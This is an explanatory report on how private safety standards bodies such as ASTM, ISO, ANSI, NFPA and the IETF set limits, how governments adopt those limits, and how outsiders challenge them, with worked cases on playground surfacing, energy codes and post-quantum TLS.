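# Private standards bodies and public challenges to their safety decisions, from product safety to frontier AI

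## What private safety standards are and how they become binding

A private standards body is a non-governmental organisation that writes technical standards for how to make, test, label or operate something. ASTM International covers materials and consumer goods. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the electrical code that most American electricians follow, UL grew out of a testing laboratory backed by insurers, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works internationally. None of these organisations can pass laws or impose fines, but governments adopt thousands of their standards, and insurers, purchasers and courts also rely on them. A limit set by a committee of volunteers can therefore determine whether a firm may sell a cot or open a building. This gives people outside the committee reason to challenge the limit, which they do through agencies,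 courts and legislatures.

Such limits are part engineering and part judgement, as the specification for playground surfaces shows. To test a surface against ASTM's specification, F1292, a technician drops an instrumented headform onto it and records how sharply the headform slows down. Two results count. The peak deceleration must stay below 200 times gravity, and a figure called the Head Injury Criterion, or HIC, must stay below 1,000, as Playground Professionals, a trade magazine, reports of the current edition. The formula for the second figure is:

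HIC = the maximum, over all times t₁ < t₂, of (t₂ − t₁) × [average of a(t) between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

Here a is the deceleration in multiples of gravity (g) and t is the time in seconds. For each stretch of the impact, the formula raises the average deceleration to the power 2.5 and multiplies it by the length of the stretch. The highest result is the score. A steady 100 g lasting ten milliseconds scores exactly 1,000, and a steady 87 g over the same time scores about 700.

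Biomechanics researchers have linked these scores to injuries. At an HIC of 1,000 an average adult runs an 18% risk of a severe head injury, a 55% risk of a serious one and a 90% risk of a moderate one, according to *An Air-Filled Bicycle Helmet for Mitigating Traumatic Brain Injury*. Olsen, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Impact Attenuation Performance of Playground Surfacing Materials*, put the risk of a moderate injury at up to 89% for a limit of 1,000 and up to 65% for a limit of 700. They also point out that the playground limit came from car-safety standards, and that American car regulators have since moved to 700. Their own study shows what the same move would cost playgrounds. They tested surfaces already in use and counted the test spots that exceeded each limit:

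| Surface | Spots above HIC 1,000 | Spots above HIC 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber tiles or poured rubber | 19.6% | 39.9% |
| Pea gravel | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| Sand | 9.8% | 26.5% |
| Wood products | 2.4% | 7.9% |

Competent engineers can disagree about whether to lower the limit from 1,000 to 700, depending on whether they focus on the injury curve or on how many children are getting hurt on surfaces that already pass. ASTM's members had this argument in 2014, when a subcommittee voted for the lower figure. Dolesh (2014), in *New Playground Criteria Adopted Amid Controversy*, reported the objection of the National Recreation and Park Association, where he was a vice president, that it had seen no specific evidence of serious head injuries on compliant surfaces. A committee member who worked for a surfacing manufacturer told him that nobody had reported one in 21 years. After a procedural appeal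 the subcommittee voted again, and many more members opposed the change. Kenneth Kutska, a playground safety specialist, recounted in Playground Professionals' *Playground Surfacing Requirements and Injury Reduction* that opponents wanted proof from playgrounds instead of from cars, and that nobody would pay for the research. He wrote that nobody had managed to answer how many deaths and life-threatening injuries society was willing to accept. When the proposal came up yet again, an opponent writing in Child in the City's *Playground surfacing (again), cycle helmets and public risk* could "see no good reason for it to return", and the limit is still 1,000.

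Committees have set different limits for the same impact. When a riding helmet hits a flat surface at 5.94 metres a second, the European standard allows an acceleration of less than 250 g and the ASTM standard less than 300 g, according to *Do equestrian helmets prevent concussion?* The Snell Memorial Foundation, a helmet-testing charity, chose 275 g but at a higher speed. The American limit for bicycle helmets is also 300 g, which *Analysis of bicycle helmet damage visibility for concussion-threshold impacts* associates with an 80% risk of skull fracture from a blow to the forehead.

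### Who writes standards, and why governments use them

American federal agencies take their definitions from *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions on private standards. The circular defines a standard as a set of rules, specifications, test methods or terms for products and processes, including related management practices. It excludes codes of professional conduct and institutional ethics. A performance standard specifies the result and leaves the method open, while a prescriptive standard specifies the material or design. F1292 is a performance standard because it accepts any material that passes the drop test. The budget office prefers performance standards where they are feasible.

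It reserves the name "voluntary consensus standards body" for organisations with five features: open participation, a balance of interests with no single interest dominant, due process, an appeals procedure, and consensus. Consensus means "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", provided that the body has considered objections fairly. Voting rules for reaching consensus vary a good deal between bodies. Conformity assessment is any demonstration that a product, process, person or organisation meets the stated requirements. It can be a laboratory test, an inspection, a third-party certificate or the supplier's own declaration. For example, F1292 is a standard, and the drop test that an installer commissions on a finished playground is conformity assessment.

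Most committee members work in the industry concerned, partly because people there know the subject. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, lists practical hurdles for others: membership fees, application procedures, drafts that outsiders usually cannot see, and finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds to read. ASTM is cheaper to join than most standards bodies. Kutska gave its fee as 75 dollars and called its process the most transparent in the world. A reader replied under his article that members whose profits would fall under a stricter limit will rarely vote for one. Both can be right, because the fee keeps few people out, but reading the ballots and attending the meetings takes days of work, which manufacturers can pay someone to do.

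Public officials also sit on committees. In the year to September 2024, staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) worked on private standards for 88 products or hazards, mostly at ASTM and UL (Reczek, 2025, *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*). Under the budget office's rules, their participation does not commit the agency to the outcome. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires European standards organisations to encourage small firms, consumer groups, environmental groups and social stakeholders to take part, and the EU funds umbrella bodies to represent them.

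Members and their employers pay fees to standards bodies and donate working time. The bodies also sell copies of their standards, and governments sometimes add grants. Little of this money goes to research. Kutska said bluntly that ASTM supplies no technical data to support a committee's decision, so the volunteers rely on whatever data they have. A limit can therefore stay unchanged for decades because no one on either side can afford the study needed to change it.

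Governments have several reasons to use these standards anyway. The budget office cites savings for taxpayers, who need not fund a parallel set of official standards, and access to expertise that agencies lack. Companies that already build to the industry's standard also avoid redesigning their products for a separate government one. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that separate national requirements raise costs and split markets. Trade law can also require governments to use international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that writes a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

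Speed is a weaker argument for adopting private standards than it looks, because an agency that adopts a finished standard skips the drafting, but somebody has to write it first. A European standard takes six years on average, and the European Commission proposed a reform in October 2026 to cut that to four, Eunews reported.

Governments still don't have to accept a committee's view of how much risk is tolerable. The budget office says agencies keep the power to determine "the level of acceptable risk". It also advises them to look harder at standards that rest on less objective factors than at those that define units or measuring methods. In practice, one document contains both kinds of content. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts child booster seats, where engineers understand the tests and measures well, with AI, where it finds value judgements hard to separate from technical detail.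 The playground dispute suggests that the two are not easy to separate for simple products either.

### Incorporation by reference in federal rules

The most direct way to make a private standard binding in the United States is for an agency to name it in a regulation without reprinting it. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference.

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires all federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may use something else if the private standard is "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but its head must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget. The office interprets "impractical" to include standards that are inadequate, ineffective, or less useful than another, so an agency that wants to depart from a private standard can nearly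 always justify doing so.

Agencies rarely choose their own standards over private ones, though. Reczek counted 83 government-written standards used in place of comparable private ones across the 23 agencies that reported for the 2024 fiscal year, excluding the Defense Department and NASA, which report differently. The reasons vary. For bunk beds, the CPSC went beyond ASTM's standard to better protect children from becoming trapped. For candle wicks containing lead, it judged the private standard technically unsound. For button batteries, it adopted UL's standard for the products that contain them but wrote its own labelling rules for the battery packaging, because no private or international standard met the requirements Congress had set.

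Once an agency has chosen a standard, it follows the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018). In the proposed rule, it summarises the standard and explains how interested people can get access to it. People have gone to court over whether that access should be free. After the public has commented, and at least 20 working days before submitting the final rule, the agency writes to the Director of the Federal Register, the official journal of the US government, to request approval. It also files a copy of the standard with the Director's office. The final rule must use the words "incorporated by reference", give the standard's title, date, edition, publisher and number, and state that the document is a requirement. The Director then has 20 working days to approve or refuse the request.

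The Director checks the document's form, including whether the people affected can obtain and use it and whether it is bound and numbered. The agency decides whether 1,000 is a safe limit, and the public can contest that limit during the comment period.

Approval covers only one edition of a standard. Later amendments and revisions do not become law until the agency publishes a notice and amends the Code. This is because, if a rule automatically adopted each new ASTM edition, a private committee could change federal law without public notice or comment. Congress has sometimes accepted something close to that. Under the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, when a private body revises a standard that the CPSC has made mandatory for cots, toddler beds or similar infant products, the new version becomes the federal standard 180 days after the body notifies the commission, unless the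 commission finds that the revision does not improve safety.

Because a rule cites a fixed edition of a standard, the cited edition can become outdated. The budget office tells agencies to review each incorporated standard every three to five years, but they do not keep up. Listings from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that coordinates standards policy, include rules that cite documents from 1971. One is a CPSC provision on electrically operated toys that cites that year's National Electrical Code. For playground surfaces, the federal accessibility guidelines, in the version that the reference site Corada reproduces, cite the 1999 and 2004 editions of F1292, though ASTM issued its latest in 2022.

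An incorporated standard is as mandatory for a firm as the regulation around it, and carries the same penalties. A firm needs permission to depart from it. For example, an employer can apply for a variance from a rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) by showing that the alternative protects workers equally well. However, if an employer follows a newer consensus standard that protects workers at least as well as the old incorporated one, OSHA inspectors treat the breach as trivial and issue no citation.

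In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* held 20,562 records covering 8,719 different standards. The second number is the better guide to the scale of incorporation, since one standard can appear in many rules. It is still approximate because the database includes some documents that agencies wrote themselves, such as the Postal Service's mailing manuals, and leaves out whole classes of federal material, such as the aviation regulator's airworthiness directives.

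### Model codes in states and cities

In the United States, state and local governments mostly regulate buildings, wiring and fire protection, and private bodies write model codes for them as well as specifications. A model code is a standard drafted as a complete law, with chapters, definitions and powers for an inspector, so that a legislature can enact it almost unchanged. The International Code Council, an association of building officials and others, publishes the International Building Code, and NFPA publishes the National Electrical Code. A new edition of each code comes out every three years.

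The code has no legal force until a government adopts it. In some states the legislature does this by statute, in others a building commission does it by regulation, and elsewhere the city council decides. The adopting text names an edition, as federal rules do, and for similar reasons. Many state courts consider automatic adoption of future editions an unlawful handover of legislative power. Unlike federal agencies, states and cities routinely remove provisions or add their own for earthquakes, hurricanes or local building trades, so neighbouring towns can enforce different editions of the same code, with different amendments.

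An adopted code is mandatory within its territory. A builder who ignores it gets no permit, fails inspection, or may have to tear out the work. A builder who wants to use a new method can ask the local official to approve it by showing, usually with test reports, that it performs as well as what the code prescribes, and can appeal a refusal to a local board. A single official may therefore decide whether an innovation is safe enough for one town, and the official in the next town may decide differently.

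States also adopt private standards for things other than buildings. Dolesh noted that F1292 is not itself a law, but that states may write it into their regulations and require local compliance. The dispute over the 700 limit worried park managers who had no vote in ASTM's subcommittee, because a state rule tied to the standard could force them to replace surfaces or close playgrounds.

Elected governments have the final say over which private standards become law, but they mainly use it to change a few provisions. A small city has nobody who could write a building code or check several hundred pages clause by clause. It can debate the few provisions that builders or firefighters complain about, but it relies on the standards committee's work for the rest, which becomes law too.

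### Presumption of conformity in the European Union

Europe adopted a different arrangement after its first attempt to harmonise product rules failed. Until the 1980s the European Community wrote the technical detail into directives, which needed the agreement of every government, and some took a decade. In May 1985 the member states' ministers adopted the New Approach, under which legislation would state only the essential requirements, for example that a machine must not expose its operator to moving parts, and standards bodies would work out the detail.

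Regulation 1025/2012 now governs the process. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised organisations to draft a standard by a deadline. CEN covers most sectors, CENELEC covers electrical goods, and ETSI covers telecommunications. The organisation has a month to say whether it accepts. Only representatives of the national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, may decide whether to accept the request and adopt the resulting standard. The Commission and the organisation then assess the standard against the request. If it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

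A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body has adopted at the Commission's request. It gains legal effect when its reference is published. A manufacturer who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the product meets the law's requirements unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

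Harmonised standards are legally voluntary. The EU regulation defines any standard as something "with which compliance is not compulsory", so a firm may ignore it. But the firm then loses the presumption that its product meets the essential requirements and must demonstrate this itself, documenting its reasoning and tests. For some riskier products, it must also go to a notified body, a government-approved outside assessor, whereas following the standard would have let it assess the product itself. Large companies with unusual products sometimes accept this. For most others, following the standard is by far the cheapest option, and it soon becomes the usual way to reach the market.

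The regulation reinforces the effect by requiring national bodies to withdraw any standards that conflict with a new harmonised standard, so manufacturers have no current rival national standard.

### Recognition as one acceptable way to comply

In a milder approach that resembles the European one, an American agency can keep its rule general and announce that it will accept a particular private standard as a way to comply.

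The Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of standards that it recognises, in whole or in part, for medical devices. A manufacturer seeking clearance for an infusion pump, for example, can declare that the pump conforms to a recognised electrical safety standard, and then need not submit all the test data reviewers would otherwise want. Using the standard is optional, and a firm that prefers another method submits its own evidence for the reviewers to judge.

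Nuclear regulation uses a similar approach alongside outright incorporation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Report* describes private standards as "an integral part of our regulatory framework". The commission has written some of them into its rules. It endorses others in guidance as an acceptable method, and reactor operators may propose a different one and defend it.

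An agency can grant or withdraw recognition quickly because it does not have to amend a regulation each time. This also gives outsiders fewer ways to challenge its decisions. A formal rule comes with a comment period and a final decision that a court can review, whereas an agency can change a list of acceptable methods with much less procedure. Even when agencies do incorporate a standard, the budget office's circular recommends that they consider accepting other suitable standards as alternatives.

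### Insurance, contracts and negligence

A private standard can bind a firm in practice even when no public authority has adopted it. Insurers, for example, can enforce a standard through the terms of their policies. In the 1890s they backed the laboratory that became UL because electrical wiring was setting fire to buildings they had insured, and they still ask about listed equipment and code-compliant sprinklers before quoting a premium. An owner who departs from the standard breaks no law, but may pay more for insurance or be unable to get it.

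Purchasers can also make a standard binding by writing it into a contract. Dolesh described how park agencies choose a HIC score, put it in the contract, and ask installers for proof from a laboratory or field test. An installer who fails to meet that score has broken the contract, whatever the state's regulations may be. When the purchaser is a government, the pressure to follow standards becomes systematic. The 1995 Act covers federal buying as well as rule-making, and under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, parties must, where appropriate, base technical specifications on international standards where they exist. A supplier can object before it bids, but afterwards it can avoid the requirement only by negotiating a change to the contract.

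Standards also matter in lawsuits after accidents. A court deciding whether a defendant took reasonable care will often hear evidence about the industry's standard, and falling short of it hurts the defence. Where a state has written the standard into law, some courts treat the breach as negligence in itself. Meeting the standard helps the defence but does not settle the case, because a jury may find that a careful firm would have done more. American judges have held since the 1930s that a whole industry can take less care than it should. The Ada Lovelace Institute draws the same lesson from medical malpractice, where expert witnesses help to establish what reasonable behaviour would have been.

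Fear of such suits probably does as much as any regulation to spread playground standards. Kutska thought that liability, "real or perceived", was making public agencies and manufacturers less willing to offer challenging equipment. Liability also makes the choice of limit matter more. If ASTM lowered its limit to 700, a park with a surface scoring 900 would break no law in a state that had not adopted the new edition, but it would be harder to defend in court after a fall.

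### Where a dispute can go

Anyone who thinks a private standard too lax or too strict has four places to take the complaint, and each can change something different.

The first place to challenge a standard is the body that writes it, where a member can vote against a draft, submit evidence and appeal. Appeals usually concern procedure. When the playground vote went to ASTM's Committee on Standards, the committee considered whether the subcommittee had followed the balloting rules, not whether 700 was the better number.

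Firms or members of the public can next petition the agency that has adopted the standard or is considering it. The agency can refuse the text, keep an old edition, add requirements or write its own rule. In Europe the Commission has a comparable role, and a member state or the European Parliament can raise objections to a harmonised standard with it.

Courts can strike down an agency's rule or award damages to someone who was hurt, but they judge the decision or accident before them and do not change the text of the private standard.

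A legislature can overrule all the others if enough members care about the subject to pass a bill. It can order an agency to go beyond a private standard, forbid a city from adopting part of a code, or set the limit itself.

When a standard becomes binding through a contract, a complainant may need none of these. For example, a park district that finds a limit of 1,000 too lax can require 700 in its next order for rubber tiles.

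## Voting and appeals inside the standards body

A standards body's rules determine who may propose a change to a standard, how many votes the change needs and what the losing side can do afterwards. ISO publishes its rules in full, so a reader can follow a proposal from the first form to the last appeal.

### From proposal to publication at ISO

ISO's members are national standards bodies, and each has one vote. A member that wants a new standard, such as one for riding helmets, must justify the project, supply at least an outline of the text and nominate someone to lead the work (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO shares these procedures with its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the current edition took effect on 5 October 2026 (Rossi, 2026).

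The committee votes on the proposal by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. At this stage, only the votes of participating members count. These are national bodies that have agreed to work actively on the committee. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four of them (five on a larger committee) must commit an expert to the work.

The experts write a working draft, and the secretariat circulates it to the committee for at least eight weeks of comment. The committee must respond to every comment but need not accept any. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus, which at ISO requires that no important part of the interests concerned maintains its opposition on substantial issues. Opponents have a right to a hearing, but sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". The chair and secretariat decide whether the opposition is important enough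 to prevent consensus.

After that, ISO counts votes instead of relying on the chair's judgement. All national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the draft, and ISO ignores any no vote that comes without technical reasons. The working group then reviews the comments and tries to satisfy the objectors. If it makes technical changes, ISO usually circulates a final draft for a six-week vote, after which nobody may alter the technical content.

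The project has 36 months to reach that final vote. If it misses the deadline, ISO cancels it automatically unless the committee has obtained the one extension allowed, of up to a year. Opponents who cannot win a ballot may therefore still stop the project by slowing the drafting.

### How five votes can stop thirteen

A draft passes ISO's formal ballots if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count towards either figure.

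Suppose that only the committee's 20 participating members respond to the helmet draft, with 13 in favour, 5 against and 2 abstaining. Excluding abstentions, support is 13/18, or 72%, which is above the required two-thirds. But opposition is 5/18, or 28%, which exceeds the one-quarter limit, so the draft fails. Under the two-thirds condition alone, the opponents would have needed seven votes to stop it.

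Very small changes in behaviour reverse the result:

| What changes | For | Against | Share against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 5 | 27.8% | Fails |
| One opponent gives no technical reason | 13 | 4 | 23.5% | Passes |
| One abstainer votes in favour | 14 | 5 | 26.3% | Fails |
| Both abstainers vote in favour | 15 | 5 | 25.0% | Passes |
| Two national bodies outside the committee vote in favour | 15 | 5 | 25.0% | Passes |

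A blocking minority's power depends on turnout as well as its size. Five opponents can stop a draft if undecided countries don't vote, so supporters gain more from persuading two indifferent countries to vote than from improving their arguments to the five. A country's size and expertise don't affect the weight of its vote, so five countries that make no helmets could block a text that every helmet-making country wants.

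The minority can only block a draft. If the draft would have tightened an existing limit, the old limit stays, and if there was no standard, there still isn't one. The chair can turn a rejected draft into a Technical Specification, a weaker type of document that ISO intends for subjects still under development. This needs only a two-thirds majority, so the thirteen, with 72% of the vote, could still publish their text in that form.

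### American and European variations

In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards, including ASTM, UL and NFPA, and approves their documents as American National Standards. It writes no standards itself. ANSI usually accepts a vote as evidence of consensus if most of the committee voted and two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, were in favour. The organisations can require more. ASTM requires 90% in the main committee's ballot, which is one level above the subcommittees where the playground dispute took place.

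Beyond counting votes, developers must promptly consider written objections from every participant, including members of the public, under ANSI (2025). If a developer cannot settle an objection, ANSI requires it to report the objection to the whole committee, whose members can then respond, reaffirm their votes or change them. A single well-argued letter can therefore reopen a ballot, but it can defeat the ballot only if it persuades voters.

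ANSI also requires balance. On safety standards, no interest category, such as manufacturers or users, should normally hold more than a third of the seats, and on other standards none should hold a majority. In *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) trace such requirements to antitrust law, trade law and government purchasing rules. They write that there is no generally accepted definition of balance and that practice varies dramatically. Whether a group counts as balanced depends heavily on how the organisation classifies its members. A consultant who works mostly for manufacturers, for example, might count as a manufacturer or as an independent expert.

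In 2026 ANSI reversed its approval of an American Academy of Forensic Sciences standard on the minimum training of forensic document examiners, who testify about handwriting and forgery. Andrew Sulner, an examiner, had complained in writing that one interest dominated the committee. The academy's *ASB Response* (2026) pointed out that two of its own appeal panels had rejected the charge. ANSI's review board suspended the approval, held a hearing on 6 August and found for Sulner. His appeal concerned the academy's handling of his claim, its efforts to recruit a balanced committee and its interest categories (ANSI, 2026). Anderson (2026), who chairs the academy's standards board, reported the reversal in *ASB – Decision of an ANSI Appeal*. The academy remains free to rebuild the committee and propose the same training requirements again.

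NFPA gives many more people a vote. According to PHCPPros, a plumbing trade publisher, revising a code takes about two years and involves public input, public comment, a technical meeting and a final decision by NFPA's Standards Council. Security Sales & Integration's *Fire Side Chat* explains that a committee can move text forward by simple majority in its meetings, but the letter ballot afterwards requires two-thirds. Anyone who still objects can file notice of a motion for the annual technical meeting, where NFPA's members vote in person.

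Attendance can be small. At the 2026 meeting, a motion on the code for motor fuel dispensing facilities passed by 128 votes to 73, according to NFPA's *2026 Technical Meeting Voting Results* (2026). An open meeting of a couple of hundred people is easy to pack, as steel companies did in 1980 in a case that reached the Supreme Court. As a safeguard, NFPA normally sends an amendment passed on the floor back to the technical committee for a ballot. If the amendment fails there, its supporters have five days from publication of the result to appeal to the council, the chair told members, according to the transcript published by NFPA (2024).

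CEN and CENELEC weight national votes by the size of the country. A standard passes with a simple majority of the votes cast and at least 71% of the weighted votes, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *CENELEC to draw up a European standard*, so a few large countries can form a blocking minority. Since July 2023, only national bodies from the European Economic Area have decided on standards requested by the European Commission (CEN-CENELEC, 2023), so the British and Swiss members can contribute to the text but cannot help decide whether to adopt it. As at ISO, a final formal vote follows the enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC have agreed to skip that vote for some overdue AI standards.

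| Body | Who votes | What a standard needs | Who may appeal, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | National bodies, one vote each | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | National bodies, for breaches of the rules or harm to trade, safety, health or the environment |
| ANSI-accredited bodies | A committee balanced by interest | Typically two-thirds in favour, with most members voting | Anyone directly and materially affected, on procedure |
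| NFPA | A balanced committee, then members at the annual meeting on contested points | Two-thirds of the committee by letter ballot | Anyone, to the Standards Council |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies, weighted by country size | A majority of members and a larger majority of weighted votes | Members only, for breaches of the statutes or internal regulations |

The last column matters most to people outside the industry. A burn victims' charity can appeal directly to NFPA's council, but in Europe it would have to persuade its national standards body to appeal on its behalf.

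### The dispute over the model energy code

The International Code Council (ICC) publishes the International Energy Conservation Code, which sets minimum requirements for insulation, windows, heating and lighting in new buildings. Federal law requires states to consider each new residential edition that the Department of Energy finds more efficient. The dispute over the 2021 edition was about who should have a vote.

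Under the ICC's procedure at the time, committees heard arguments and made recommendations, but officials of member governments cast the final votes online. Home builders and equipment makers could propose changes and speak but could not vote at that stage. A member city had four, eight or twelve votes depending on its population. Before the vote in late 2019, city networks and energy-efficiency groups urged local governments to register voters, and turnout rose sharply. The officials approved an edition that the Department of Energy later estimated would cut energy use in new homes by about 9%.

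Builders' associations appealed, questioning whether the new voters were eligible and whether the ICC had checked them properly. Gas associations also appealed, arguing that requirements to wire new homes for future electric appliances and car chargers had nothing to do with conserving energy and therefore fell outside the code's scope. In 2020 the ICC upheld the vote but accepted the argument about scope and removed the wiring requirements that officials had approved.

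In March 2021 the ICC's board went further and moved the energy code to the kind of procedure ANSI accredits. Two balanced committees, one for homes and one for commercial buildings, would decide the text. Government officials would hold about a third of the seats, so in this case the balance requirement took control away from government. Builders welcomed having a vote. Many cities and states objected that the board had taken the decision away from the people who enforce the code and answer to the public for it.

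The new committees went against the gas industry's wishes and put provisions for electric-ready wiring and car charging into the draft 2024 edition, partly through a compromise among their members. Industry groups filed another round of appeals, which the ICC's appeals panel recommended rejecting. In March 2024 the board of directors nevertheless decided that several of the provisions fell outside the scope it had set for the code in 2021, and moved them to appendices.

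An appendix has force only where a state or city specifically adopts it, so supporters of the wiring have to win the argument again in each place. A ruling on scope was enough, so the board did not have to find that the wiring was unsafe or too expensive.

### Rough consensus at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical protocols, has no formal members and holds no binding votes. The chairs of a working group declare "rough consensus" after reading the arguments on its public mailing list. Since 2025 this method has faced a long series of appeals over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic.

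At the start of a TLS connection, two computers agree on a secret key. A large quantum computer could break the conventional method, and an attacker can record traffic now to decrypt it later. NIST therefore standardised a replacement, ML-KEM, in 2024. A hybrid connection uses ML-KEM and a conventional method together, so an attacker has to break both. The disputed draft specifies ML-KEM alone. Its supporters want shorter messages and a stable reference for purchasers whose rules require ML-KEM alone. Its opponents fear that an undiscovered weakness in ML-KEM would expose every conversation recorded since deployment. They don't claim that anyone has broken it.

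The chairs declared consensus to adopt the draft as group work on 15 April 2025, and the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained the same day. IETF appeals go from the chairs to the responsible area directors, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). Bernstein has used every step. He argued that the chairs had misjudged consensus, that the directors had failed in their duty to "attempt to resolve the dispute" (Bernstein, 2025), and that officials were wrong to discuss his complaint in private.

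The responsible director had refused to process the complaint because Bernstein's document disclaimed rights that the IETF requires contributors to grant, including the right to modify their text. The IESG upheld this refusal in its first ruling, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025). It also held that private discussion was allowed as long as decisions and reasons were public, but declined to rule on whether consensus had existed. Bernstein appealed again two weeks later. IESG (2025) dismissed the repeated procedural points but acknowledged that the question of consensus remained unresolved, and asked for a fresh evaluation of the adoption call. The evaluator agreed with the chairs. Bernstein (2026) then asked the IAB to undo the adoption, arguing that an official had overstated the support and understated the opposition. The IAB denied the appeal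 on 30 June 2026.

Opponents did much better in the working group itself. The chairs found no consensus to publish after a first call for final comments, which ended in December 2025. During the second, in February 2026, Kobeissi (2026), another cryptographer, asked the chairs to record a "blocking objection", and a supporter of the draft replied that rough consensus "is not veto-based". In the mailing-list thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, one opponent counted 22 to 21 against publication in that round. Someone else replied that the IETF does not vote, and that chairs may disregard dozens of people who join just to register opposition. That is a reasonable defence against vote packing, but it lets the chairs decide whose opinion matters.

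On 19 July, after a third call, the chairs declared rough consensus to publish, putting support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had reached that figure, they declined to release further analysis. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026), a consultant's account of the exchange, calls the group's decision defensible but faults the counting. A body may rely on its chairs' judgement, but other people need to be able to check any fraction the chairs publish.

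The objections also changed the ML-KEM-only draft. One critic withdrew his technical objections after a revision, and the chairs added new security warnings in July. The draft would be an informational document, and its registry entry would mean that the IETF takes no position on its suitability. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026), published in August, gives the hybrid method the stronger status of a standards-track document. The IESG opened the ML-KEM-only draft to comments from the whole IETF on 30 July and was to decide after the 13 August deadline. As of 1 August, nobody had appealed against the chairs' July declaration.

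### Why appeals test procedure

None of these appeals produced a ruling on whether the document examiners needed more training, whether new homes should have electric wiring or whether ML-KEM is safe on its own. This limit is explicit for American standards. According to the Laser Institute of America's *Z136 Consensus Process*, ANSI approves the process a developer uses to write a standard, not the standard's content, so appeals to ANSI cannot raise technical issues. An appellant can still complain that a committee ignored a technical argument, because ANSI counts that as a failure of due process, but the appeal fails if the committee considered the argument and rejected it.

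Standards bodies defend the limit on appeal panels by pointing to the committee's specialists and balance of interests, which the few people on a panel lack. They argue that if the panel could replace the committee's number with one it preferred, the losing side would always appeal, and the panel would have more influence than everyone who had worked on the draft. IAPMO, which publishes the Uniform Plumbing Code, applies the same reasoning to its board. The board defers to the council that hears appeals and, according to IAPMO, intervenes only in extraordinary circumstances, to protect the integrity of the process.

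The argument is strongest when the committee is balanced and has the evidence it needs. Neither was clearly true of the playground standard, where manufacturers had the time to attend and nobody would pay for research. An organisation can follow all its own rules and still keep a poor limit, and an internal appeal does not help in that case.

ISO's and the IETF's written rules allow somewhat broader appeals. An ISO member can appeal a decision on the grounds that it harms safety, but an appeal against a draft must raise a question of principle or a threat to ISO's or the IEC's reputation. The IETF's rules let a participant argue that a group has made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger the quality of its work. In the ML-KEM case, though, the IESG considered whether the group had reached consensus, which it could determine from the mailing list without judging the cryptography.

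Procedural appeals can still change the content of a standard. The playground subcommittee reversed itself when an appeal led to a second ballot, and the ICC's rulings on scope removed requirements from the energy code. Appeals can also delay a standard, depending on the body. ANSI suspended its approval of the forensic standard while it heard Sulner's case, but ISO continues work on a draft up to and including the final vote while an appeal is pending.

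## Taking a dispute to a safety agency

An appeals panel at a standards body seldom decides whether a limit is safe enough. A government agency can, because it has the power to write its own limit. For most household goods in the United States, that agency is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, the commission must in some circumstances rely on a private standard (a "voluntary standard" in the Act) that already covers a hazard, instead of writing a rule.

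### From petition to final rule

Anyone can petition the commission for a rule. The U.S. Code requires the commission to grant or deny the petition within "a reasonable time" and give its reasons. Congress set no fixed deadline, so a petition can wait for years.

If the commission takes up the subject, it can begin with an advance notice that describes the product and the injuries, lists the options, and explains why existing standards seem inadequate. In the notice, the commission asks for comments and invites companies and trade groups to submit a standard it could adopt, or to announce a plan to write or revise a voluntary one. Since 2008 the commission has been able to skip this step and start with a proposed rule.

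The commission publishes the full text of the proposed rule with a preliminary estimate of its costs and benefits. If a trade group has offered to revise its standard, the commission must explain why it does not expect an adequate revision within a reasonable time. People can then comment in writing or speak at a hearing.

Before issuing the final rule, the commission must find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. Anyone the rule harms then has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The judges ask whether the findings are supported by substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept.

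### When the commission must defer to a private standard

The commission must rely on a voluntary standard if following it would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and the industry is likely to comply substantially. If either condition fails, the commission may write its own rule, but it must explain which condition failed and why. It also may not deny a petition because of a voluntary standard unless that standard meets both conditions.

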